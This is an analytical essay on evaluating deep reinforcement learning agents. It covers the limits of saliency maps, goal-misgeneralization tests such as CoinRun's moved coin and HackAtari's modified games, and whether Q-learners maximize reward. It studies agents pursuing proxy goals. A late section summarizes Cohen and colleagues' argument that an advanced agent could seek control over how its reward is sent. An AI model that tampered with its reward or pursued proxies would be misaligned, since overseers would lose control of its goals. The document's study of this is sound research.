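Atari screens contain a lot of duplicate information. In Breakout, the bricks determine the score, and the ball appears in all four frames of a DQN's input. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the latest frame, but their agents had a recurrent layer that carried over information from earlier frames. In Pong, their map showed very little saliency on the ball as it approached the agent's paddle. They took this as evidence that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this opponent.

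That may be right, but the agent could also have used earlier frames to work out where the ball would be. Blurring the ball in every frame since the opponent's last shot would help to tell these explanations apart. Pong maps have also misled people in the other direction. They showed bright patches on the ball and both paddles, but people could not tell from them that the agents' performance would collapse when the opponent froze.

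Masking objects in pairs would catch the simplest cases of duplication. A screen with 20 objects has 190 pairs, which a network can process quickly. But three or more objects can also share information, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

### What researchers have claimed from maps

To see how researchers use these maps, Atrey and colleagues started from 90 papers and found, in 11 papers, 46 claims about Atari agents that cited saliency maps as evidence. All 46 were claims that the agent was focusing on the bright regions, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

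Two of those three were Annasamy and Sycara's edits to Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. The third relied on more runs of the game.

Some claims based on saliency maps would be hard to test. One is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. A researcher can count how often the agent shoots at divers, but it's unclear what observation would show that it had mistaken them for enemies. To make the claim testable, a researcher could ask whether the Q-values stay roughly the same when an enemy replaces a diver in the same place.

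A low rate of follow-up experiments doesn't mean that the claims are false. It means that nobody had given them much chance to fail.

### Changing the pixels and changing the game

Atrey and colleagues also have a more basic objection. A saliency map comes from changing pixels, but people use it to talk about tunnels, enemies and aiming. Those are facts about the game. They distinguish three kinds of change:

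| Kind of change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | pixels only | adding faint noise to a frame |
| Semantics-preserving | the game state, but not the concept under study | reflecting the whole Breakout screen |
| Fat-hand | the game state and the concept too | moving the player to a new position |

Gradient and blur methods mostly test how the network responds to distorted frames. The game would never draw half a ball smeared over its surroundings, so the network has not been trained on such a frame, and its response may reveal little about how it treats a real ball. A distortion can also leave the concept intact. For example, a slightly blurred paddle is still in the same place, so the network still has information about its position.

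This objection needs a small qualification for an ordinary DQN, because the network receives only four frames. If a pixel edit and a change to the game state produce identical frames, they also produce identical Q-values. The advantage of changing the game state is that the resulting frames are ones the game could really produce. The researcher can also let the game continue and see how the true return has changed, which is impossible if only the pixels were edited.

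### The shifted tunnel and the Amidar enemies

Atrey and colleagues tried this on their actor-critic agents. In Breakout, the saliency maps were bright around a partly finished tunnel, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. They argued that if this idea is right, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright area with it.

The saliency on the tunnel weakened when the researchers shifted the whole pattern of bricks left and strengthened when they shifted it right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern still didn't carry over. They conclude that the saliency depends heavily on location, not just on the presence of a tunnel.

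This is good evidence against reading the original map as "the agent recognises tunnels", but weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at them, because the researchers measured saliency after the shift and not where the agent sent the ball. If maps are unreliable, a changed map can't refute a claim about behaviour, just as the original map couldn't prove it. Counting how often the ball hits the shifted tunnel would test aiming more directly.

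Their other example starts from the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, as one would expect if the agent watches for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers compared each enemy's distance from the player with its saliency in object maps. For three of the five enemies the correlation was close to zero, for one it was −0.275, and for another it was 0.119, which is in the wrong direction. (The table gives one of the near-zero correlations as −0.298, but its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.030, so this is probably a misprint.)

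The researchers then moved salient enemies closer to or farther from the player. The correlations between distance and saliency ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was significant. This test is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the researchers set the distances themselves. Similarly, editing the digits of the score in Amidar had changed how the agent played but hardly changed the score's saliency.

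The paper overstates its findings when it says that there was no correlation for the other kinds of map either. In its own results for blur maps, all five enemies tended to be more salient when they were nearer, with weak but consistent correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, a weak effect remained for only one of them (−0.126, p = 0.01). So people who thought that nearby enemies looked brighter were right, at least about blur maps, but they were wrong to assume that distance was the cause.

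Distance may also be the wrong thing to measure. A nearby enemy moving away is less dangerous than a more distant one heading for the player, so an agent could avoid enemies very well even if its saliency maps depended little on distance. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to suggest explanations, then testing those explanations separately.

### Checking maps against random networks

Some methods fail a much simpler test, introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018). If a map shows what a network has learned, then destroying that learning should change the map.

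For a linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so randomising the weights randomises the explanation too. In a deep network, the researchers randomise the layers one after another, starting at the output, and compare the map with the original after each step. They also randomise single layers while leaving the others unchanged.

A related test trains a second network on shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ. Guided backpropagation works like an ordinary gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that in these tests, its maps looked sharp and convincing but did not depend on the model's weights or training data.

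Huber and colleagues applied the randomisation test to DQNs trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods that perturb the input, including SARFA and the blur method. Maps from the blur method depended much less on the output layer's weights than did maps from a simple method that covers patches of the screen.

The blur formula suggests a reason. Suppose blurring a region changes the last hidden layer by $d$. With the output weights $w_a$ for each of $m$ actions, the saliency is

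$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (w_a \cdot d)^2$$

Replacing the output layer's weights with independent random ones of variance $\sigma^2$ gives an average result of $\tfrac{1}{2} m \sigma^2 \lVert d\rVert^2$. The map then mostly shows how much each region disturbs the hidden layer, regardless of how the output layer uses that disturbance. Using only the chosen action makes the result depend far more on the particular weights. For normally distributed weights, the ratio of the standard deviation to the average is $\sqrt{2/m}$, which is 0.47 for nine actions and 1.41 for one.

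Huber and colleagues tested one version that uses only the chosen action and another that replaces the blur with black. They also point out that the check can only identify methods that don't work at all. A map can change completely when the weights change and still be wrong about the trained network.

### Uncovering the screen a little at a time

To measure how good the maps are, Huber and colleagues start with a fully covered screen and uncover 84 of its 7,056 pixels at a time, in the order the map ranks them. If the map is right, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly. They score each map by the area under the recovery curve.

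One study tested how well saliency methods recover the Q-value and, separately, the advantage, and their performance differed considerably between the two. A method can therefore be good at identifying what determines the level of a DQN's values but poor at identifying why the DQN ranks one action above the others, or the reverse.

The test has its own problems. A half-covered screen is as unnatural as a blurred one. Earlier work had also found that results depend on what covers the screen, so Huber and colleagues used both black and random pixels. They chose the settings for some of the methods using scores on this same measure, so the comparison shows how well the methods can do after tuning.

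### The dispute over guided backpropagation

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion about gradient-based maps in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* They studied Q-networks with separate value and advantage branches, along with A3C agents, on Breakout and Seaquest. Plain gradients gave very noisy maps, and guided backpropagation gave the clearest and steadiest ones. They argue that Adebayo and colleagues' criticism of guided backpropagation doesn't seem to apply to reinforcement learning.

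They judged this by looking at the maps, and their list of experiments doesn't include randomising the weights of a trained agent. Without that test, clear outlines around the fish and the submarine don't show that the maps reflect what the agent learned, because an edge detector would also produce those outlines.

Some saliency maps are harder to explain by edge detection alone. One Seaquest agent stayed at a certain depth and shot at whatever appeared to its left or right. Its map was strong on a fish at that depth and nearly blank on fish elsewhere, whereas an edge detector would have outlined them all. The value branch's map also marked the oxygen bar, although this agent never learned to surface. The bar may have raised or lowered its Q-values without making "up" the best action, but nobody tested this by changing the bar.

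Rosynski and colleagues also used the maps to find programming errors. One of their networks scored over 3,000 points in Seaquest, so the score alone gave no reason to suspect a mistake. But the network's value branch had strong but chaotic gradients, which led them to a wrongly connected layer and a fault where the two branches merge. Critics of saliency maps don't object to this kind of use, because the researchers confirmed the errors by inspecting the code.

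*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of randomisation tests depend on the images used. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation marked that object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. If an image contains only one object, every network's map may fall on it. Many Atari screens have a few objects on a plain background, so a trained network and a random one could produce similar maps there for the same reason.

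### Recent evaluations

Newer work hasn't resolved this. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to make maps more systematic by measuring how an agent's saliency shifts during training. It uses relevance propagation, which divides an output among the units of the layer below and repeats this down to the pixels. Averages over many frames are less open to cherry-picking than a single picture, but a method that misses duplicated information in one frame will probably miss it in the average too.

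Another approach compares agents' maps with human gaze. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work in which the maps became more like human gaze as training progressed. But even when the two match, a network can use the same object differently from a person, as the paddle in Pong shows. If a network relied on a faint texture, a more accurate map might even match human gaze less closely.

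Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that the main difficulty is the lack of a known right answer. They note that Greydanus and colleagues verified only the case where they had inserted the feature themselves. Maier, Bayer and Krauss rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it. Both versions exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a reference emulator in 64 games. Researchers can therefore test an explanation of the *console* against its known workings.

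This doesn't provide a right answer for a trained Q-network, whose workings remain unknown. It might help with the gap between pixels and game state, though. If $z$ is a byte of game memory and $x_i$ are the pixels, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial z} = \sum_i \frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial z}$$

One could examine how a Q-value responds to the ball's stored position instead of to thousands of separate pixels. The console's logic jumps between whole numbers and has no true gradient, so Maier and colleagues supply an artificial one. Their demonstration traces the path from the joystick to the screen, so using the method on an agent would need separate checks.

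### From a map to a tested claim

None of this makes maps useless. A bright oxygen bar in Seaquest is a good reason to investigate the oxygen bar, and the investigation could go like this:

1. Write down a claim that could turn out false. Atrey and colleagues suggest a pattern that links a salient concept to something the agent has learned and then to a behaviour. Here, the bar is salient, so the network has learned how much oxygen is left, and it will surface when oxygen runs low. A separate claim about value would be that all the Q-values fall as the bar shrinks.
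2. Check the map. Randomise the network's layers and see whether the bar stays bright. Draw one map for the average Q-value and another for the gap between "up" and the best other action. Mask the bar in all four frames at once.
3. Set the oxygen to several levels in the emulator's memory, leaving the submarine, the fish and the divers where they are. Let the game draw the frames.
4. Make a comparison change, such as repainting a patch of the same size beside the bar. If the Q-values respond just as strongly, the network may be reacting to any unusual change in that area.
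5. Record the average Q-value, the gap and the greedy action over many different states. If the average falls with the oxygen but "up" never becomes the best action, the claim about value survives and the claim about surfacing fails.
6. Let the agent play on from the altered states and count how often it surfaces in time. Repeat this with several networks trained from different random starting weights, since one network may have picked up a habit that the others lack.

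## What happens when the cue and the reward are separated

To see what an agent does when a cue no longer leads to reward, researchers change the game after training and let the agent play it with its weights frozen. This shows the agent's behavior over a whole game, whereas editing one screen at a time can show only how the network's output responds to the cue. An agent that has learned what produces reward should still play well, but one that relied on a cue should make mistakes that reveal which cue it used.

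### Losing a skill and misdirecting it

A low score after such a change can mean that the agent has stopped acting competently or that it is competently doing the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports both failures in one agent. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order, which it wasn't given at the start. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

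When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully past every obstacle and received repeated penalties.

With the upside-down view, the agent could no longer act competently. With the bad partner, it stayed competent but produced the wrong outcome, even though the training reward had been correct. This is goal misgeneralization, and here it was the worse failure. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this task, while the agent that followed the bad partner scored well below zero.

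Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formal way to tell the two failures apart. Take a record $\tau$ of what the agent did. Calculate how probable it is if the agent pursues some reward function $R$, and how probable it is if the agent is a "device", a fixed rule $d$ that turns inputs into actions:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

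Here $\eta$ is the weight given to each reward function or rule before seeing the record. If the agent earns little reward in the changed game and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

The researchers tried this on artificial paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares. For paths that led to the goal's old position, the method gave a probability above 0.999 that they came from something goal-directed. For paths that wandered randomly unless they happened to meet a memorised route, it gave about 0.07. But the devices in this test could detect only what kind of square was directly in front of them, so a fixed rule with more input might have explained the first set of paths too. Langosco and colleagues also concede that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. In a video game, people have to judge from what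 the agent does. (Whether such behaviour amounts to having a goal is a separate question.)

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the changed game. They provisionally consider an agent capable if it needs only a little extra training to do the task well. Without this condition, an agent that can no longer recognise a coin would count as pursuing something else.

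### Moving the coin in CoinRun

The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a platform game. In training, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the end are the same event. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward, and touching it ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and then placed the coin at random reachable spots.

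The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues plot how often this happened but don't give a percentage in the text. They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident. Their agents touched the coin slightly more often than that, so it probably still had some influence on their behavior.

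Shah and colleagues repeated the test with V-MPO, another actor-critic method, and averaged the results over ten training runs. As a control, they made the coin invisible. The agents' average reward hardly changed, which suggests that they touched the coin only when it happened to be in their way.

Training did not favor the coin over the end of the level, just as it did not favor the pellets over the counter for the network in the pellet corridor. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended outcome or gives more frequent feedback. Moving right fits this description because it helps from the first step of a level, long before the coin comes into view.

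When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often. Running past the coin in those levels reduces the average reward over all of training by at most 0.2 points per level. But each time it happens, the critic has predicted a large reward and the agent gets nothing, so a rare level can still produce a large update.

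In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere in a level, including places where they had never encountered one.

Varied training doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agents improved, but they kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

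### What the CoinRun critic learned

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, in one of the few studies to test a value network directly after separating a cue from reward. They averaged the critic's estimates over 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without.

The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference to it at any stage. The researchers conclude that the critic had attached value to the end of the level instead of the coin. A gradient saliency map marked the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

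Discounting explains little of the rise towards the end. These agents used $\gamma = 0.999$, so a coin 100 steps away is worth $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, of an immediate one. Most of the rise probably comes from the falling risk of dying, since an agent near the end has already passed most of the hazards. The critic's estimates are therefore sensible in ordinary levels.

Whether the critic's estimates are wrong in the changed levels depends on where the coin is. A critic estimates the return the agent will get if it keeps playing as it does now. If the agent is going to run past a coin in the middle of the level, that coin adds nothing to its return, and an estimate that leaves it out is correct by accident. At the end of a level with no coin there, the agent will get nothing, so a high estimate is wrong. The comparison at the end of the level is therefore stronger evidence that the critic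 relied on a cue.

A Q-network would be different, because a Q-value estimates the return from acting *well* afterwards. A coin within reach should raise the Q-value regardless of what the agent usually does. Running the same 950 images through a Q-network trained on CoinRun would therefore test the coin's effect at every stage of the level.

### A wall the agent can walk through

"Move right" and "go to the end wall" predict the same behaviour as long as the wall is solid, so Langosco and colleagues made it permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin used to be. An agent that sought the critic's highest estimate would stop there, or come back after passing through the wall. But the agents kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases.

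A result of 114 out of 114 means the true rate is very likely above 97%. This is good evidence that the policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues take the result to mean that the policy and the critic learned different proxies.

The mismatch is less surprising than it may sound, because the critic affects the policy only during training, by way of the error

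$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 9 to the position beside the wall and 6 to the position beyond it. Walking through earns no reward, so $\delta = 0.999 \times 6 - 9$, or about −3, and training would make that step less likely. But no training level had let the agent walk through the wall, so it had never received this correction. It had learned only that moving right was good nearly everywhere.

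The states beyond the wall were also new to the critic, so its estimate may have dropped there because the images were unfamiliar, rather than because it had learned to value the wall itself.

A greedy Q-learning agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, but that alone doesn't determine what it would do at a permeable wall. "Right" would have had the highest Q-value in most training states, and it might still have the highest on the other side of the wall, even if all the Q-values there were lower. If so, the agent would keep walking right while its value estimates fell.

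### Q-networks on easier versions of Atari games

Neither CoinRun study trained a Q-network. Most of the evidence on Q-networks comes from modified Atari games. In *Generalization and regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling tested whether DQNs could play other versions of the games they had trained on. According to Blüml and colleagues' summary, the DQNs failed to transfer their skills to more complex versions. But a more complex game can be harder for any player, so a lower score doesn't show that the agent had relied on the wrong cues in the original game.

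Blüml and colleagues therefore built HackAtari mainly to make games easier. For example, it can stop the cars in Freeway, where the player leads a chicken across a busy road.

They tested agents on 17 games with 32 changes in all. The agents had trained on the ordinary games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions. To allow for changes that make points easier or harder to get by luck, the researchers subtract the score of random play, $R$, from the agent's score, $M$, before comparing:

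$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{changed}} - R_{\text{changed}}) - (M_{\text{normal}} - R_{\text{normal}})}{|M_{\text{normal}} - R_{\text{normal}}|}$$

A value of −100% means that the agent has become no better than random play.

For 15 of the games, people also played one changed version. The table gives the scores of the ordinary DQN, random play and the human players.

| Game and change | DQN, normal | DQN, changed | Random, changed | People, normal | People, changed |
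|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: player looks like a paint roller | 867 | 71 | 1 | 115 | 360 |
| Asterix: Obelix version | 10,212 | 3,812 | 2,063 | 1,358 | 20,384 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars | 1,064 | 0 | 0 | 269 | 242 |
| Bowling: pins at the top | 34 | 41 | 90 | 110 | 192 |
| Boxing: player recoloured red | 92 | −2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball recoloured red | 123 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
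| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 | 198 | 8 | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 | 602 | 202 | 997 | 674 |
| Pong: opponent frozen | 19 | −15 | −21 | −15 | −12 |
| River Raid: shooting restricted | 14,030 | 757 | 520 | 2,407 | 13,223 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 | 268 | 0 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
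| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 126 | 238 | 287 |
| StarGunner: no mountains | 59,269 | 50,838 | 656 | 2,436 | 2,937 |

By the formula above, DQN lost more than 80% of its advantage over random play in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA had the smallest drops among the agents that play from pixels, but its scores still fell by more than 50% in 10 games. Blüml and colleagues report larger drops for the others, including C51, iterated DQN and PPO.

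The formula works poorly when a change alters what things are worth. In Asterix, random play scores 2,063 in the changed version and only 219 in the normal one, so each item is probably worth about ten times as much. C51's score rose from 7,766 to 81,812, so it was probably collecting about as many items as before. DQN's score fell to 3,812, and if the items are worth ten times as much, its play declined even more than its score did.

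### Whether the comparison with people is fair

The human study matters to the argument because it is supposed to show that the changed games aren't harder. According to the appendix, 160 people completed it, and the researchers kept 128 after removing those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. The main text gives 128 in one place and 134 in another, but the final dataset has 128, or eight or nine people per game.

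Each person practised the normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 with their score recorded, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. They did much better on the changed version in 11 games and somewhat better in two. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

Everyone played the changed version last, so some of the improvement must come from practice. A group that played the normal game twice would have shown how much. Blüml and colleagues suggest tiredness as one reason for the decline in Ms. Pac-Man, so playing the changed version last may also have lowered scores.

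The players were also beginners. In Pong, they lost by an average of 15 points before the change and 12 after it, with substantially overlapping confidence intervals. DQN lost by 15 with the opponent frozen, so it had fallen from expert play to roughly their level. In Space Invaders, DQN still outscored them.

A bigger problem is that people could learn during the 15 minutes, while the agents' weights stayed frozen. A person who sees an odd-looking paddle in Breakout can work out within seconds that it is the paddle. It would be fairer to compare the agents with each person's first game on the changed version, or to train the agents on it briefly. Brief training would also test Shah and colleagues' condition, because an agent that recovers after very little training had probably kept most of its competence.

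None of this explains away the results. Stopping the cars in Freeway clearly makes the game easier. The human study is more useful for changes whose effect on difficulty isn't obvious, such as the new maze in Ms. Pac-Man, and it doesn't support calling that change a simplification.

### Whether a drop on an easier game proves a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues argue that because the changed games are no harder for people, an agent whose score drops must have been relying on shortcuts, meaning it chose the right actions for the wrong reasons. Their argument rules out difficulty as the cause in most of the games. But an agent can fail at an easy game for several other reasons, and the 32 changes seem to include examples of at least three.

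**The network can fail to recognise an object after its colour changes.** In Boxing, recolouring the player took DQN's score from 92 to −2. In Breakout, its score fell from 123 to 4 when the paddle and ball changed colour, but was 144 when only the bricks did. DQN receives greyscale frames, so these changes only affected brightness. The network's filters had presumably learned to find the ball at one brightness, because training never required them to find it at another.

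The network had probably tracked the ball, as it should, and then could no longer detect it. Agents that receive masks or lists of objects instead of ordinary pixels were hardly affected by changes of colour, which fits this explanation. It would therefore be odd to say that the network had used the ball's brightness as a proxy for reward.

Moving the shields in Space Invaders one pixel to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them three pixels cut it to 475. On the shrunken frame that the network receives, three pixels become about one and a half. The shift hardly affects how one should play, so DQN must have depended on the shields' exact position. It may have memorised safe spots and firing positions, or the shifted edges may have disturbed its filters.

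PPO and IMPALA lost much less in this test. Q-learning doesn't clearly explain the difference, because M-DQN's drop was also large but iterated DQN did slightly better than normal after the one-pixel shift. The paper also describes PPO's network inconsistently, with the 2015 DQN's layers in the main text and IMPALA-style layers in an appendix. The difference could therefore come from the network instead of the training method.

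**Taking the monkeys and coconuts out of Kangaroo removes the agent's source of points.** The player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo at the top of the screen. The change makes the way up safe, yet DQN's score fell from 9,669 to 19 and PPO's from 13,525 to 0.

Blüml and colleagues note that the agents had prioritized killing enemies over rescuing the baby. If so, the agents had lost their main source of reward. Punching monkeys was not a false cue, because it earned reward in training. The agents had been pursuing reward that way and had never properly learned to earn it by rescuing the baby.

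The same is probably true of Seaquest without enemies. The only points then come from rescuing divers, and the DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied had mostly shot enemies and never collected more than two divers. These results show that the agents' skills were narrow, but not that their Q-values depended on something unrelated to reward.

**The greedy action keeps the agent where it is.** With all the cars stopped in Freeway, DQN, C51 and iterated DQN scored 0 and M-DQN scored 0.38, while PPO scored 7.6 and IMPALA 35. A simple mechanism could produce this pattern. Suppose a Q-network assigns 2.1 to staying put and 2.0 to moving up on the unfamiliar screen. The chicken stays, and since nothing else moves, the next four frames are the same as the last four. The network then computes the same Q-values, so the chicken stays again.

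In this evaluation, there are no passing cars to change the picture, as there would be in normal play, and the agent is no longer learning. During training, it would receive no reward for staying, and its estimate would come down. The evaluation used random actions only once in every 1,000 decisions, and sticky actions only repeat the previous action. An agent that instead samples its actions from a policy's probabilities would eventually take a step and see a new picture.

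On this account, a value error of 0.1 in a single situation is enough to reduce a good Q-network's score to zero, and nothing keeps its errors that small in situations it hasn't trained on. The account also fits another version of the change, labelled as stopping the cars at the edge. Iterated DQN still scored 0 in that version, but M-DQN scored 40 and C51 scored 34, both better than in the normal game, so stopped cars alone don't make those two networks fail.

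Unfamiliar pictures probably don't explain all of these results. In StarGunner, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stood still, although stationary ones had presumably never appeared in its training. Agents that receive a clean list of objects instead of pixels also did badly after many changes to how a game works, and unfamiliar pixels can't explain those failures. However, the list can still contain combinations of positions that never came up in training.

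One could defend the paper's conclusion by defining "shortcut" more broadly, since an agent that can find the ball only at one brightness has in some sense not understood Breakout. But that definition would make every failure on an easier game a shortcut, so the term would add no information about what the network had represented.

### Why the kind of failure matters more than the size

A low score is weak evidence for a particular cue because other explanations predict it too. Suppose a drop has a 90% chance of happening if the agent relied on a cue, and also a 90% chance if the new picture merely confuses the network. Observing the drop then doesn't favour either explanation. But suppose the agent runs to the far end of the level, avoiding every enemy on the way. That has perhaps a 90% chance if it learned "move right" and a 5% chance if it is confused, so seeing it makes the first explanation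 18 times more likely relative to the second. (The percentages are made up, but the CoinRun result is convincing for this reason.)

Scoring *worse* than random play may be a sign of directed behaviour, as it was for the agent that followed the bad partner. In HackAtari's version of Bowling with the pins moved, random play scores 90, while C51 scores 37 and iterated DQN scores 26. These agents may still have been aiming at where the pins used to be.

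In River Raid, however, DQN scored 439 after the colours were changed, compared with 1,476 for random play, and the other agents tested on ordinary pixels also scored below random. An agent that can't recognise the river's banks may steer the same way every time and crash immediately, while random steering keeps it near the middle for longer. A network can therefore score below random just because it doesn't recognise what is on the screen.

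One experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* largely avoids the problem of strange pictures. In a small grid world, agents collect apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters that chase them. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always around, and then let it play for 200 steps.

By then the monsters were often all gone, and shields had become useless. The agent still collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Nothing on the screen had a new shape or colour, and the agent could clearly still collect things. It had never received any reward for picking up a shield. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it does not show how any value estimates changed.

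### Experiments that predicted a particular mistake

The most informative experiments started from a guess about what the agent would do wrong. Matthew Barnett made one such guess in 2019, when he suggested a game with keys and chests. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. If there are many chests and few keys in training, an agent might learn to value keys for their own sake.

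Langosco and colleagues built the game as a maze, trained a PPO agent with twice as many chests as keys, and then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward.

The agent also made a mistake that the guess hadn't covered. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys that the agent already holds, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Like the score in an Atari game, this display only records past success.

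The cheese maze also tested an earlier idea, and the permeable wall tested two competing guesses, but the researchers had no single prediction for a further maze. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had relied on colour more than shape. It's less clear that this was a mistake, since the training reward is equally consistent with seeking yellow things and seeking lines.

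These results all come from actor-critic agents. The closest result for Q-networks is from Pong, where a decision tree had already shown that the opponent's paddle was a cue before anyone froze it. But the researchers tested only the prediction that the agents would start to lose. For the other HackAtari games, they predicted a lower score but not what the agents would do instead.

The changed games allow more specific predictions. If C51 aims at the old position of the pins in Bowling, its throws should cluster there, and returning the pins to that position should make the same throws hit. If a Q-network is stuck in Freeway because nothing on the screen changes, moving the chicken up by a few pixels should sometimes get it going again. If the Kangaroo agents depend on punching monkeys for reward, putting one monkey back near the bottom of the screen should draw them toward it and away from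 the safe route to the baby.

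## Whether choosing the highest Q-value pursues reward or a proxy

The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun chose their actions with a policy. An agent built on a Q-network looks more like it is pursuing reward, because at every step it estimates the return from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent could be described as always pursuing reward but sometimes being wrong about where the reward is, or as pursuing whatever its estimates depend on, which happened to correlate with reward in training. Both descriptions fit an agent that plays well, so the difference matters only if they predict different behaviour in some situation.

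### The case that a Q-learner maximizes reward

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Q-learning fits that description closely, because if its Q-values are exactly right, always choosing the action with the highest one maximizes expected return. On this view, a DQN that follows the opponent's paddle in Pong is still maximizing points, but with a poor estimate of which move will score.

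Silver and colleagues went further in their 2021 paper *Reward is enough*, proposing that maximizing reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce most of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. They didn't claim that every trained network develops these abilities. In a passage quoted in tkukurin's reading notes, they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent needs, and say that the result depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and its inductive biases (its tendency to learn some solutions more readily than others).

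In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an advanced agent that has to learn its goal while planning in an unknown environment. Suppose people send it a large reward whenever something in the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them, rather than the state of the world, and no observation can refute this. If the world is in a good state and the reward arrives, both hypotheses fit. If the state is good but the reward fails to arrive, the agent records no reward, which fits the hypothesis about the sending better. An agent that acts on this hypothesis has an incentive to take control of how its reward is sent.

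Cohen and colleagues make this argument only under certain assumptions. The University of Oxford article *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* identifies two assumptions behind their conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources like energy. In the article, Cohen asks whether researchers can design agents that avoid these assumptions. A DQN is not the kind of agent they describe, because it has no model of the world to plan with and forms no hypotheses about its goal.

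Part of the argument still applies. The correct Q-values depend on the reward that arrives, whatever the designers meant it to represent. If some sequence of joystick moves made the emulator send reward without any brick breaking, the correct Q-values would favour that sequence. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or considering only near-term reward, as one possible remedy, and a DQN is already rather myopic. Its correct Q-values would barely favour a trick that took a minute to produce reward.

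### How far the maximum reaches

A DQN agent also takes its maximum over only a few learned values, at most 18, and it doesn't look ahead to see what its actions will lead to.

An agent could look ahead by trying every sequence of $n$ actions in a copy of the game, adding up the real rewards, and using the network only to estimate what comes after. If the network's estimates are off by at most $d$, the values from this search are off by at most

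$$\gamma^n d$$

With a deep enough search, the network's errors would hardly matter, and the agent could fairly be said to maximize the real reward. But with 18 actions, a ten-step search has to cover $18^{10}$, or about 3.6 trillion, action sequences. With a discount factor of 0.99, that search could still leave 90% of the original error, since $0.99^{10}$ is about 0.90.

An ordinary DQN doesn't search, so its choices are only as good as its learned estimates. The claim that it maximizes reward depends on those estimates being right in the situation it faces.

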